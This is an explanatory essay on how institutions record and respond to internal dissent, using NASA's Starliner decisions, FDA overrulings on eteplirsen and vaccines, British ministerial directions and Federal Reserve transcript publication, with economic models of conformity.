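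At a risk of 0.7%, both sides should have expected the flight to succeed, so the safe landing did not prove O'Connor and Scolese wrong, and nobody seems to have treated their votes as a false alarm. But both were near the top of NASA, and Griffin described them as old friends, so their careers, like the NRC division chief's, are a poor guide to how junior staff would fare. Hale said that before Columbia some people would have kept quiet in the meeting and then complained in the hall that they didn't understand why it was safe to fly. He thought that had changed, though he was one of the managers responsible for changing it.

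### What went wrong with Starliner

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which manages the contract, wanted two companies that could do this, so that a problem with one would not leave the agency without transport. SpaceX's Dragon capsule began regular flights in 2020. Some of Starliner's thrusters failed on both uncrewed test flights before NASA launched it with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard on 5 June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. The crew and controllers recovered four thrusters and docked. For most of the summer, NASA and Boeing argued about whether the astronauts should come home in it.

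In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate, and it published the team's findings on 19 February 2026. The report is 312 pages long, and its section on the organisation draws on 66 interviews, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Byrne (2026) counted 61 formal recommendations. The investigators named three root causes, all organisational. NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to understand the capsule it was accepting. Boeing's systems engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified limits. The Commercial Crew Program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers.

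This pressure built up well before launch. The mission was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before launch. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA administrator in December 2025, wrote to staff that witnesses routinely believed the programme's management "could only succeed if Starliner launched". In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), he blamed NASA as well as Boeing, because NASA had accepted the capsule and launched the crew.

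Once Starliner was in orbit, the burden of proof was again reversed. Some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Leaders from Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew home in it. Interviewees thought some presentations of the data were closer to lobbying than analysis, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto quotes another who recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." As in the model of NHS whistleblowing, staff who expect an objection to fail have little reason to make it, even if nobody forbids it.

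The optimism of the mission's leaders may also have come partly from the shuttle program. The investigators noted that several of them had worked on shuttle operations, and some interviewees suspected that this affected their judgment. The crew of a damaged shuttle often had nowhere to shelter and no other way down, so accepting the risk of re-entry could be the only choice. Wilmore and Williams, by contrast, were on a space station, and a Dragon could collect them.

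It was often unclear who would make the decision. The roles of the Commercial Crew Program, the space station programme and Boeing overlapped, according to SpaceQ (2026). Roulette reported for Reuters that one official told the investigators there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". A formal dissent needs a decision to object to and a manager above it to hear the appeal. In the middle of the summer, Starliner's reviewers had held many meetings and widely expected a particular outcome, but there was no decision yet for a worried engineer to appeal.

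The meetings made matters worse. The mission management team published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it decided how the crew would return. Technical teams said this left them too little time to study the data, and staff outside the programme complained that they did not see all of it. According to the Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, some people were told their questions were "too detailed" or "out of scope", and there was no system for making sure someone dealt with them later. The programme's own staff felt overwhelmed by outside input. Agendas, shared data and a list of open questions would have helped both groups.

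Interviewees also described yelling in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that witnesses described people berating safety engineers on muted microphones. NASA's dissent rules forbid retribution, but a supervisor can technically comply by leaving someone's job and pay alone while colleagues make it miserable to raise another objection.

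### The cautious side still won

On 24 August 2024 NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew, a decision that officials said was unanimous. Engineers still could not predict how much use the thrusters could take before they failed. The agency ultimately treated this uncertainty as a reason not to put people aboard, whereas before the losses of Challenger and Columbia it had held uncertainty against the engineers who raised it.

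Some officials had defended the process at the time. Russ DeLoach, then NASA's safety chief, said in August 2024 that he was focused on combating "organizational silence", even if that slowed decisions. Asked about rumours of formal dissents, officials said there was not yet a consensus to dissent from. DeLoach said most people had simply wanted more data. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, acknowledged some tension but denied that there had been yelling and screaming, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

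Stich's account is hard to reconcile with the interviews, though they may partly describe different months. The investigators placed many of the worst meetings early in the mission and said that things improved after Boeing changed key personnel. The 66 interviews deserve more weight on this point because Stich ran the programme being criticised, but witnesses were recalling events months later, and the published quotations don't show how many people shared each view. The investigators called crew safety the primary focus of discussion, but Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* reported that some staff felt it was less central than it might have been.

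Isaacman is not a neutral source either, because he had flown twice with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor, and was criticising decisions made under a previous administrator. But the investigators had finished their report in November 2025, before he took office.

NASA's formal structure probably gave dissent some of the weight it lacked in meetings. The investigators found that the technical authorities and other parts of NASA felt ignored, and that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, said the programme and Boeing had signalled that a return on Starliner was the expected outcome, while other parts of NASA did not concur. Those groups could hold out because their authority did not depend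 on the Commercial Crew Program. They could also offer a good alternative, bringing the astronauts home on a Dragon, and without it the same objections might have failed.

Starliner landed safely on 7 September. Stich said it was hard to watch a successful landing after leaving the crew behind, but that NASA had made the right decision. The landing was poor evidence that the cautious side had raised a false alarm, because one of the crew capsule's thrusters had failed during the descent. Officials said at the time that none of the problems would have prevented a safe return with the astronauts aboard. Investigators later stressed that the failure had left no backup for one direction of control, and that losing the last thruster there would have killed a crew.

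NASA did not declare a mishap until it published the report, although the costs were more than a hundred times the $2 million threshold for Type A, its most serious category. Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation had contributed to the delay, and that the programme had at first investigated itself. Precourt argued that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was in charge of deciding how the crew returned. The recommendations include rotating people out of high-pressure jobs, protecting time for analysis and holding a day of discussion about accountability and trust. It is too early to know whether they will make dissent easier on a crewed mission, because no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

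NASA handled a dispute about its Orion capsule more openly. In 2022 the capsule's heat shield lost chunks of material on an uncrewed flight around the Moon. NASA decided to use the same kind of shield on Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, but to change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. In January 2026 Isaacman had engineers go through the analysis with outside critics while reporters watched. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, still opposed the flight. NASA went ahead, and the crew returned safely in April. Camarda got a hearing that Boisjoly and Rocha never had, but he had already left the agency, so he was not risking a job there.

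## Overruled drug reviewers at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and vaccines companies can sell in the United States. Its staff must record their recommendations and disagreements, and the agency publishes much of this record when it approves a new drug. Outsiders can read what reviewers wrote before a superior overruled them, and later compare both sides' reasoning with new evidence. One of the fullest records concerns eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA approved in 2016 against the unanimous advice of its review team. The record did not change that decision, and similar records did little to protect vaccine reviewers when new leaders overruled them in 2025.

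### What goes into the file

The FDA's rule on decision records is section 10.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 10.70). According to FindLaw's text of the rule, the file on every significant FDA decision must explain the basis for the decision and include the recommendations of the individual employees who handled it. It must also show any significant disagreements and how the agency resolved them. Anyone working on the matter can add a memo with their own views.

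Authors must sign and date their documents. Nobody may alter or remove a document after that, so corrections go into a new one. Memos outside the file have no official effect, which stops a manager from settling a dispute with a private note. Memos in the file must stick to the issues and leave out personnel complaints, so a reviewer who suspects retaliation has to report it somewhere else.

The rule covers the agency's internal file and does not require publication. A 2007 law requires publication for newly approved drugs, and the published material must describe disagreements within the review team. The law does not require this for rejected drugs, so outsiders can study approvals that reviewers opposed much more easily than rejections they opposed.

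### How a reviewer can appeal

A reviewer who wants to do more than put a memo in the file can appeal. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) described the process at the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which handles most medicines. The reviewer writes a "dispute statement" to the manager one level above whoever made the decision. That manager answers in writing, and the reviewer can keep appealing up to the centre's director.

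If the decision could seriously harm public health, the reviewer can ask for a special panel. The centre's ombudsman and its director decide whether the case is serious enough. The panel normally includes a technical expert, someone from a list the reviewer supplies and, if possible, someone from outside the agency. It advises the director, who makes the final decision.

An agency-wide board, chaired by the FDA's chief scientist, sits above the centre. The board checks whether the centre followed its own procedures, considered the evidence and gave the reviewer a proper hearing, but it does not rule on the science. The commissioner, who runs the FDA, then decides whether to send the case back to the centre.

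These procedures assume that the centre's director can judge the dispute. In the eteplirsen case, the director was one of the two sides.

### The argument over eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Patients make almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscle cells. They gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is meant to make muscle cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin. Roughly 13% of patients have mutations suitable for the drug.

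The dispute was about accelerated approval. The FDA can grant this to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement used in place of a direct measure of benefit to patients. The drug's effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must run further trials to confirm that benefit. Both sides accepted dystrophin as a suitable surrogate but disagreed about how much was enough.

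The first trial had only 12 patients. A 2013 article and a Sarepta press release reported large increases in dystrophin, but the FDA found the measurements unreliable. Better tests after 180 weeks of treatment found an average of 0.93% of the normal level, and few patients had usable pretreatment samples for comparison. The agency then asked for early results from a second trial. Among 12 patients treated for 48 weeks, the average increase was at most 0.32% of the normal level, and only one patient gained more than 1%.

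Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, compared this to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a pavement under 10 inches of snow. Experts had suggested that patients needed about 10% of the normal level to benefit measurably. Boys in the first trial had also declined about as fast as untreated boys. An outside advisory committee had voted 7–6 against accelerated approval in April 2016, before the second trial's results came in.

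Janet Woodcock, the centre's director, agreed that the increase was small and the trials were badly flawed. But she found no evidence for a minimum useful level, and thought the 10% figure came from tests that overestimated small amounts. She cited a study in which boys whose mutations may let them make traces of dystrophin kept walking about two years longer than others. In Sarepta's first trial, boys with more dystrophin also tended to decline less on a scale of movement. Unger replied that nine of these boys showed little sign of the same pattern in a six-minute walking test.

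Unger and Woodcock both accepted that laboratories measured dystrophin too differently for anyone to compare Sarepta's results reliably with published ones. Unger concluded that nothing linked a 0.3% increase in dystrophin to a benefit, and that Woodcock had to show such a link. Woodcock thought the same uncertainty about measurements undermined the case for a 10% minimum. As with NASA's launches, much depended on who had the burden of proof.

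Woodcock told the advisory committee that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but think little about the harm of rejecting one that works. Her point was fair for a fatal disease with no approved treatment. If approving a working drug does nine times as much good as approving a useless one does harm, doctors' threshold formula supports approval at any probability above 10%. But the severity of a disease lowers only the probability needed and doesn't make the drug more likely to work. Unger accepted that some patients might benefit, but he didn't think the chance met the legal standard. He also saw more potential for harm, since boys could get infections from the catheters for their weekly infusions, give up steroids that were helping them or stay out of trials of better drugs.

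### How the appeal ran

Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016 she told the reviewers she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen drafts of their final reviews. In July she gave them about two days to comment on her written reasoning. Only three people did, and only John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs, seriously challenged it. Another reviewer knew the relevant research well but stayed quiet because they believed Woodcock had already decided. That reviewer asked for anonymity when speaking to the appeal board.

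Unger and Woodcock agreed to skip the special panel because Woodcock would have had the final say on its advice. Unger appealed to the agency-wide board on 18 July. Three weeks later Borio, who chaired the board as acting chief scientist, reported that Unger had been given an adequate chance to make his case, as he himself had conceded. The board also found that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence, and it did not recommend sending the case back to her.

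The board still feared that her early involvement "could have chilled scientific debate". It also pointed out that the process would end without anyone at any level formally reviewing Unger's scientific argument. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. Borio added that she did not think the data supported approval.

The board used dated documents to check Woodcock's account. In her memo of 14 July, she wrote that she had read Unger's memo, but he did not finish it until two days later. She had probably seen a draft. She told the board that the final version would not have changed her mind and that Unger was "entitled to his own opinion".

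Woodcock's signed reasons did not mention Sarepta's finances, but the subject came up in the board's interviews. She said that the company "needed to be capitalized" and that without an approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. This troubled Califf, according to BioPharma Dive, but after asking her about it he concluded that she had decided purely on the scientific evidence. He may have been right, but a decision record contains only the reasons that the decision-maker chooses to write down, and without the appeal this one would not have included the company's finances.

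Califf decided the appeal on 16 September, deferring to Woodcock. He wrote that he would overrule a centre director only if the data could not support the director's decision, and he found that Woodcock had not given in to outside pressure. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. He later explained that he didn't think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). The FDA approved the drug three days after his decision.

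Califf had a good reason for restraint, but it meant nobody independent ruled on the scientific question. Before the 2006 shuttle launch, Griffin personally weighed his engineers' objections and took responsibility for the risk. An expert panel could have examined Unger's case without letting a politician decide it or leaving Woodcock to judge her own decision.

Unger was still adding to the record on 14 September, when he emailed Califf to ask that it reflect that the key conclusion had "no scientific basis" and was a judgment call. BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta's DMD Drug* quotes the email. The FDA later released internal documents from the dispute.

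Publication came too late to affect the approval, but it let outsiders check both sides' predictions. Woodcock wrote that a planned randomised trial of a related drug could help show whether dystrophin predicted benefit. That trial eventually tested two related Sarepta drugs and missed its main goal in November 2025, although the company said the pandemic had disrupted it. Unger had predicted that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked. At the end of 2025 it was still on sale, and no trial had confirmed a benefit.

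Unger had also feared that the approval would set a precedent. Califf wrote that the programme's shortcomings should not set a broad precedent, according to Lincoln Daily News. But in 2019 the FDA approved one of the two related drugs after a trial in which patients' dystrophin reached only about 1% of the normal level. The later evidence fits Unger's warnings better than Woodcock's hopes, though it does not prove that eteplirsen is useless.

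### Aducanumab and Elevidys

The FDA's reviewers disagreed about aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen had stopped two identical trials early because they looked likely to fail, but a later analysis of one of them suggested that a high dose slowed the disease. The clinical reviewers found this persuasive, but the statisticians did not. In November 2020, ten of 11 outside advisers voted against treating that trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

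Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial, so the drug's benefit was never confirmed. In a trial of lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, treatment modestly slowed decline. This lends some support to the agency's choice of amyloid as a surrogate, but it doesn't settle the statisticians' doubts about Biogen's trials.

Peter Marks twice overruled FDA reviewers on Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Marks directed the agency's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which covers vaccines and gene therapies. In 2023 he approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds because it made their muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin. A larger trial missed its main goal that October, but Marks thought some of the other results were encouraging. In June 2024 he extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those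 who could no longer walk.

In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment, and that November the FDA withdrew its approval for patients who cannot walk. The reviewers had objected mainly to the weak evidence of benefit. The deaths did not show whether the treatment works, but a serious risk is much harder to justify without clear evidence of benefit.

### Vaccines and the opposite kind of overruling

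In 2025 Vinay Prasad, the new director of the FDA's biologics centre, began overruling staff who wanted broader approvals. Prasad, a cancer researcher who had criticised COVID-19 boosters for healthy people, had replaced Marks in May. The Trump administration had forced Marks out after disagreements with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fortune (2025) noted that officials in Prasad's position can overrule staff but rarely do.

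The career staff had concluded on 1 April that Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine met the standard for everyone aged 12 and over. About 30 scientists supported that recommendation, according to KEYT. Prasad limited the approval to people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots* reported that the chair of the review team wrote in a memo that the change followed requests from Prasad and a special assistant to the commissioner. Readers could therefore see both the original recommendation and who had asked for the change.

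On 30 May Prasad imposed similar limits on Moderna's new vaccine, mNEXSPIKE. In *Center Director Override Memo*, Prasad (2025) praised the reviewers' work but explained why he disagreed. The main trial had compared the vaccine with an older one, but no placebo-controlled trial had measured how well the older one worked against recent variants. He doubted that higher antibody levels reliably meant fewer severe infections. COVID-19 had also become much less dangerous, while young men still faced a risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) from this type of vaccine.

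Some of this was reasonable. The largest trial of mNEXSPIKE had vaccinated 5,706 people, so a side effect that never appeared among them could still plausibly affect as many as one in 1,900. But to show that the vaccine did healthy people more harm than good, Prasad also needed to compare its harms with the illness it would prevent. He cited analyses that had found net harm, but gave no estimate of his own for how many hospital stays or cases of myocarditis to expect. If the vaccine would have been safe and useful for the people it was withheld from, the restriction was a false alarm. Restricting a vaccine isn't automatically the cautious choice, because it protects people from side effects but leaves some of them more exposed to the disease.

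The staff also had reason to expect the result. Ten days before the Moderna memo, Prasad and the commissioner, Marty Makary, had published a policy of limiting COVID-19 vaccine approvals in this way unless companies ran new trials. A health department spokesperson told CBS News that it was "a distortion of the facts" to say Prasad had overruled the scientists, although the title of Prasad's memo included the word "override". NTD's *Top FDA Vaccine Official Overruled Reviewers 3 Times on COVID-19 Shots* noted that before joining the agency, Prasad had criticised its leaders for overruling staff, including over a gene therapy.

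Califf's reason for deferring to Woodcock looks weaker after these cases. He had wanted career staff to decide on individual products, and in 2024 he estimated that they did so 99.95% of the time. But deferring to a centre's director keeps politics out only if the director is independent of politicians, and Prasad was the administration's choice. The special panel in the drug centre's procedure would have been little help against a director like him, because the director has the last word.

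Prasad left the agency in spring 2026. By then, according to RAPS, news outlets had reported that he had overruled reviewers to refuse or delay several other products, including Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine and a treatment for Huntington's disease. The FDA agreed to review the flu vaccine about two weeks after first refusing to. The public had to rely largely on companies and anonymous officials for information about disputes like these, because there was no approval to trigger publication of the file.

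A new commissioner may not change much. *FDA nominee Overton parries vaccine questions at Senate hearing* (Gardner, 2026) reported that Overton promised in September to "follow the law" on key decisions. The existing rules require the agency to record its reviewers' views, but a centre's director can still reject them.

### What happened to the reviewers

The FDA seems to have lost some experienced people over the eteplirsen dispute. The anonymous reviewer told the board that at least two members of the team had left or were leaving after the decision process and the outside pressure. Lincoln Daily News reported around the time of the approval that Ronald Farkas, the lead reviewer, had recently quit. People can also leave out of frustration or exhaustion, so these departures are not evidence of retaliation. Unger alone received 2,792 emails urging approval, and some of the messages to the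 agency were abusive.

Unger kept his job, and Citeline's *FDA’s Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent* describes him criticising the approval at a public event while still running his office. He was a senior official, like NASA's O'Connor and Scolese, and junior reviewers on the same team said much less. The board thought his perseverance and personality had also helped him be heard.

Califf told a conference in November 2016 that the people involved were "still working together", and other FDA leaders saw no long-term effect on staff, according to Pink Sheet. But less than two months had passed since the approval, and the leaders had an obvious interest in saying that the dispute had done no lasting harm.

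Two of the agency's top vaccine officials also left in 2021 after questioning Marks's decision to approve COVID-19 boosters. Press reports quoted by Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of Prasad and Makary, described low morale under the two men and many employees looking for other jobs. The overrulings may have contributed, but so may the agency's mass layoffs. RAPS mentioned allegations that Prasad had treated subordinates abusively, but these do not establish what happened or whether it was related to dissent.

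A memo that Prasad (2025) sent to all of the centre's staff that November is more direct evidence of pressure. He wrote that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children and announced stricter requirements for most new vaccines. He said he welcomed debate, but told staff who disagreed with the centre's new principles to submit their resignations. Reviewers still had the right to put a signed objection in the file, but nobody can remove one, so objecting would also give the director a permanent record of who disagreed with him.

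## Publishing disagreement: British ministerial directions and Federal Reserve transcripts

A record of dissent can protect reviewers or expose them, depending partly on how much of it other people will read. When a British minister insists on spending that a department's top official cannot justify, the government normally publishes the official's objection and the minister's order, but not the arguments that led up to them. The US Federal Reserve waits five years, then publishes nearly everything its members said at their meetings to set interest rates. Both cases are about money, not physical safety. The British system seems to make objecting safer for the official. At the Federal Reserve, publication led members to prepare more, but it probably also made newer members less willing to disagree.

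### The official's letter and the minister's order

A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a British government department, and is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The accounting officer may have to defend a failed project before the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending. According to the government's guide *Public spending*, the accounting officer should personally approve all significant policies and projects in advance.

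HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for these approvals. Regularity means the spending has a legal basis and the necessary permission from Parliament and the Treasury. Propriety means it meets high standards of public conduct. Value for money means no alternative, including doing nothing, would be a better use of public funds. Feasibility means the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

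If a proposal falls short, the official raises the problem with the minister and they try to resolve it. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Civil Service World that "a long period of vigorous argument" follows. The minister may change the proposal or drop it. A minister who wants to go ahead anyway must give a written order, called a ministerial direction. The Institute for Government says the official has a duty to ask for this order. The official then carries out the policy, but the minister is responsible for it.

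Since 2011 the government has presumed that it will publish directions unless they must stay confidential, according to its online collection, *Ministerial Directions*. The official must show a confidential direction to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and of the committee that oversees the department, and say when the secrecy is likely to end, according to a Treasury answer on the website Parallel Parliament. The public cannot tell how many confidential directions there are. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*, replied for the Treasury that the government does not publish that information.

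A published direction shows that the minister overruled the official, and it gives the official an unusual reason to speak up. An accounting officer's approval is easy to trace, unlike silence in the threshold model. An official who approves a doubtful scheme may have to defend it alone before the committee, while one who asked for a direction can show the MPs the minister's letter. Riddell said that permanent secretaries wanted the letter for this protection.

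A ministerial direction in February 2026 covered the terms on which the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, was leaving. A permanent secretary wrote to the Prime Minister to request the direction and gave reasons, and the Prime Minister confirmed it in a second letter with his own reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026) made both letters public on 16 February. This was a very awkward subject for an official to raise in writing with the head of the government, but the official was following a set procedure, which makes a request look less like personal defiance.

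A direction doesn't always mean that the minister and officials have quarrelled. In June 2020 the government published six directions from Alok Sharma, the business secretary, on schemes to support companies during the pandemic. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reports that officials doubted the schemes would be good value for money and that Sharma overrode their concerns. Many of the companies could have failed while officials waited for better evidence. An official could honestly report that the case for a scheme fell short of the value-for-money standard and still think the minister was right to take the risk.

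### Do officials hesitate to ask?

By 2015, the Institute for Government had counted 55 ministerial directions since 1990, only five of them since the 2010 election. That is about 2.5 a year before the election and one a year after it. Civil Service World reported seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. Durrant's *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* calls the 2020 total the highest ever.

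These totals measure dissent poorly. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide ‘statutory cover’* reported that before Brexit, the Treasury told permanent secretaries to seek directions for preparatory spending if they were unsure that Parliament had authorised it. An official who fully supported the spending might have sought a direction only for legal cover. In 2020 some directions simply let departments exceed their budgets.

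The evidence on whether officials hold back is indirect. The government published no directions between 2011 and 2014, just after it had adopted the presumption of publication. The rate before 2010 would have produced a total of seven or eight in 2012, 2013 and 2014 alone. Officials may have become reluctant to start a public row, or ministers may have dropped their weakest proposals to avoid one, which would mean the new rule was working well. Durrant writes that ministers who receive a warning normally choose another option, which favours the second explanation, but the count alone is not enough to show which is right.

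Officials may have more to fear now. *The ministerial-civil service relations reset hasn't gone to plan* (Bryer, 2026) describes badly strained relations between ministers and officials, including the sacking of Olly Robbins, the top official at the Foreign Office. His sacking followed a scandal over Peter Mandelson and was not about a direction, but other permanent secretaries could still conclude that their jobs are less secure than they thought. A direction protects them from blame for the spending but not from a minister's resentment.

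In Northern Ireland the worry is that officials ask for directions too often. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 105 directions there between 1998 and October 2022, compared with 82 at Westminster, five in Scotland and one in Wales. Excluding those about COVID-19, the totals were 54 in Northern Ireland and 67 at Westminster, which runs a far larger government. The auditors wrote that a request can be a sign of strength, because the official is upholding the rules, or of risk aversion, if the aim is to pass responsibility to someone else. They recommended finding out why Northern Ireland had so many.

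Some of the extra requests had good explanations. Eight cited affordability, at a time when the region's government had collapsed and had no agreed budget. The local Public Accounts Committee had found no inappropriate directions by the end of its term in 2022. But 14 directions had received no scrutiny, because the Assembly was not sitting and there was no committee to read them. Wales's single direction in 24 years is harder to interpret. It could mean that officials and ministers there settled their disagreements well, or that officials rarely pressed their disagreements.

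### How the Fed's members learned about the transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year to set the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. When every seat is filled, seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks join the debate, but only 12 of these 19 members have a vote at any one time. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes.

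In October 1993, as Congress pressed the Federal Reserve, most FOMC members learned that the staff had also typed up nearly every word of their meetings and kept the copies. According to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year lag. It did not formally extend this policy to new meetings until February 1995, but members would have thought the extension very likely from November 1993 onwards. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had told Congress that publication would discourage people from testing half-formed ideas. He feared it would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

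The members neither chose nor expected this change, so economists could compare how the same people spoke when they thought the debate was private and when they knew it would become public.

### Why publicity might make people conform

A five-year-old debate is of little use to financial markets, so the transcripts matter mainly for members' reputations. Concern for reputation could improve the debate, because a member who expects historians, politicians and future employers to read the transcript has more reason to study the data before the meeting. In a well-known model by the economist Bengt Holmström, people work harder when observers can judge their performance more precisely.

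But the same concern can make people copy each other. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why in a 1990 model of advisers who do not know how good they are. Good advisers tend to see the same evidence, while bad ones see noise. If two advisers make the same mistake, observers may conclude that both were good and that the evidence misled them, but they have no such reason to excuse an adviser who is wrong alone.

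Suppose two advisers must say in turn whether interest rates should rise. Each has a 50% chance of being good. Good advisers see the same evidence, which points to the correct answer 80% of the time, while a bad adviser's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Observers later learn the correct answer, and they assume that both advisers reported their evidence honestly. They would then put these probabilities on the second adviser being good:

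| Second adviser's report | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Suppose the second adviser's evidence contradicts what the first has just said. The two pieces of evidence are equally reliable, so either answer is equally likely to be correct. Agreeing gives the second adviser an average rating of about 56%, while honest disagreement gives 33%. The second adviser therefore does better to agree, and the decision-maker hears two matching opinions that reflect only the first adviser's evidence.

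If the second adviser had to answer before hearing the first, reporting the evidence truthfully would give an average rating of 50%, compared with 36% for reporting the opposite. A reviewer who writes down a judgment before the boss speaks has less to gain from conforming. When Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, he spoke first in the discussion of what to do about interest rates.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that an adviser may shift a report towards the consensus even with no colleague to copy. Suppose most forecasters expect 2% inflation, but an adviser's own evidence points to 4%. If the consensus and the evidence deserve equal weight, the adviser's best guess is 3%. Observers will later judge the adviser by how close the reported evidence was to actual inflation. Since the adviser expects 3%, claiming to have seen evidence for 3% is safer than reporting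 4%. Observers who realise this will trust such reports less, and some of the adviser's information is lost.

However, advisers who know they are good may exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus to look confident. Publicity could therefore produce either conformity or exaggerated disagreement. Hansen and colleagues expected newer committee members in particular to conform, since they probably know less about their own ability and have less of a reputation. They cite Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, who said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

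### What changed after 1993

Official votes understate disagreement on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front largely to the chair's unusual power. When Alan Greenspan was chair, only about 7.5% of official votes were dissents, but members voiced disagreement over the interest rate roughly 30% of the time.

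Ellen Meade read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded 1,205 stated preferences, noting whether each speaker wanted a lower rate than Greenspan proposed, a higher one, or the same. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used data from the transcripts to test a model in which members care about their careers. It found that members were less inclined to voice dissent from the chairman after they learned of the transcripts. An earlier version with the same title (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported that incentives to dissent had changed both for interest rates and for the "bias", the committee's signal about its next move.

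This kind of comparison cannot easily separate the effect of publicity from other changes around 1993. The economy was recovering, so there may have been less to argue about. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. An influential 1993 paper by the economist John Taylor on how to set interest rates may also have made debates narrower and more technical.

Hansen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by comparing newer members with experienced ones. A recession or a new theory affects the whole committee, but career worries should affect newcomers most. The main sample covered four years on either side of the change and the 19 members who were serving when it happened. Software counted the words, questions and numbers in their remarks and sorted what they said into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade.

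They also split each meeting into two discussions. In the first, members described the state of the economy, using material they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, they debated interest rates and had to react to Greenspan's proposal. The table shows the average changes per member per meeting, and then how much more or less a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

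| Measure | All members, economy | All members, interest rates | Newcomer gap, economy | Newcomer gap, interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +57 | +92 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −1.0 | No clear gap | −1.6 |
| Questions | No clear change | −0.4 | No clear gap | −0.5 |
| Figures quoted | +3.7 | +1.9 | +4.2 | +1.6 |

The debate on interest rates became more scripted. Members made about 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words. Part of the fall in statements may not be real, because the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions. The editing should have less effect on the gap between newcomers and veterans, since it presumably applied to both groups.

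Newcomers seem to have prepared more. Relative to veterans, they quoted more figures than before and brought a wider range of topics into the discussion of the economy. But in the debate on interest rates, they spoke up less often and kept to fewer topics. Judging by their language, they also became about three percentage points more likely, relative to veterans, to go along with Greenspan's proposal.

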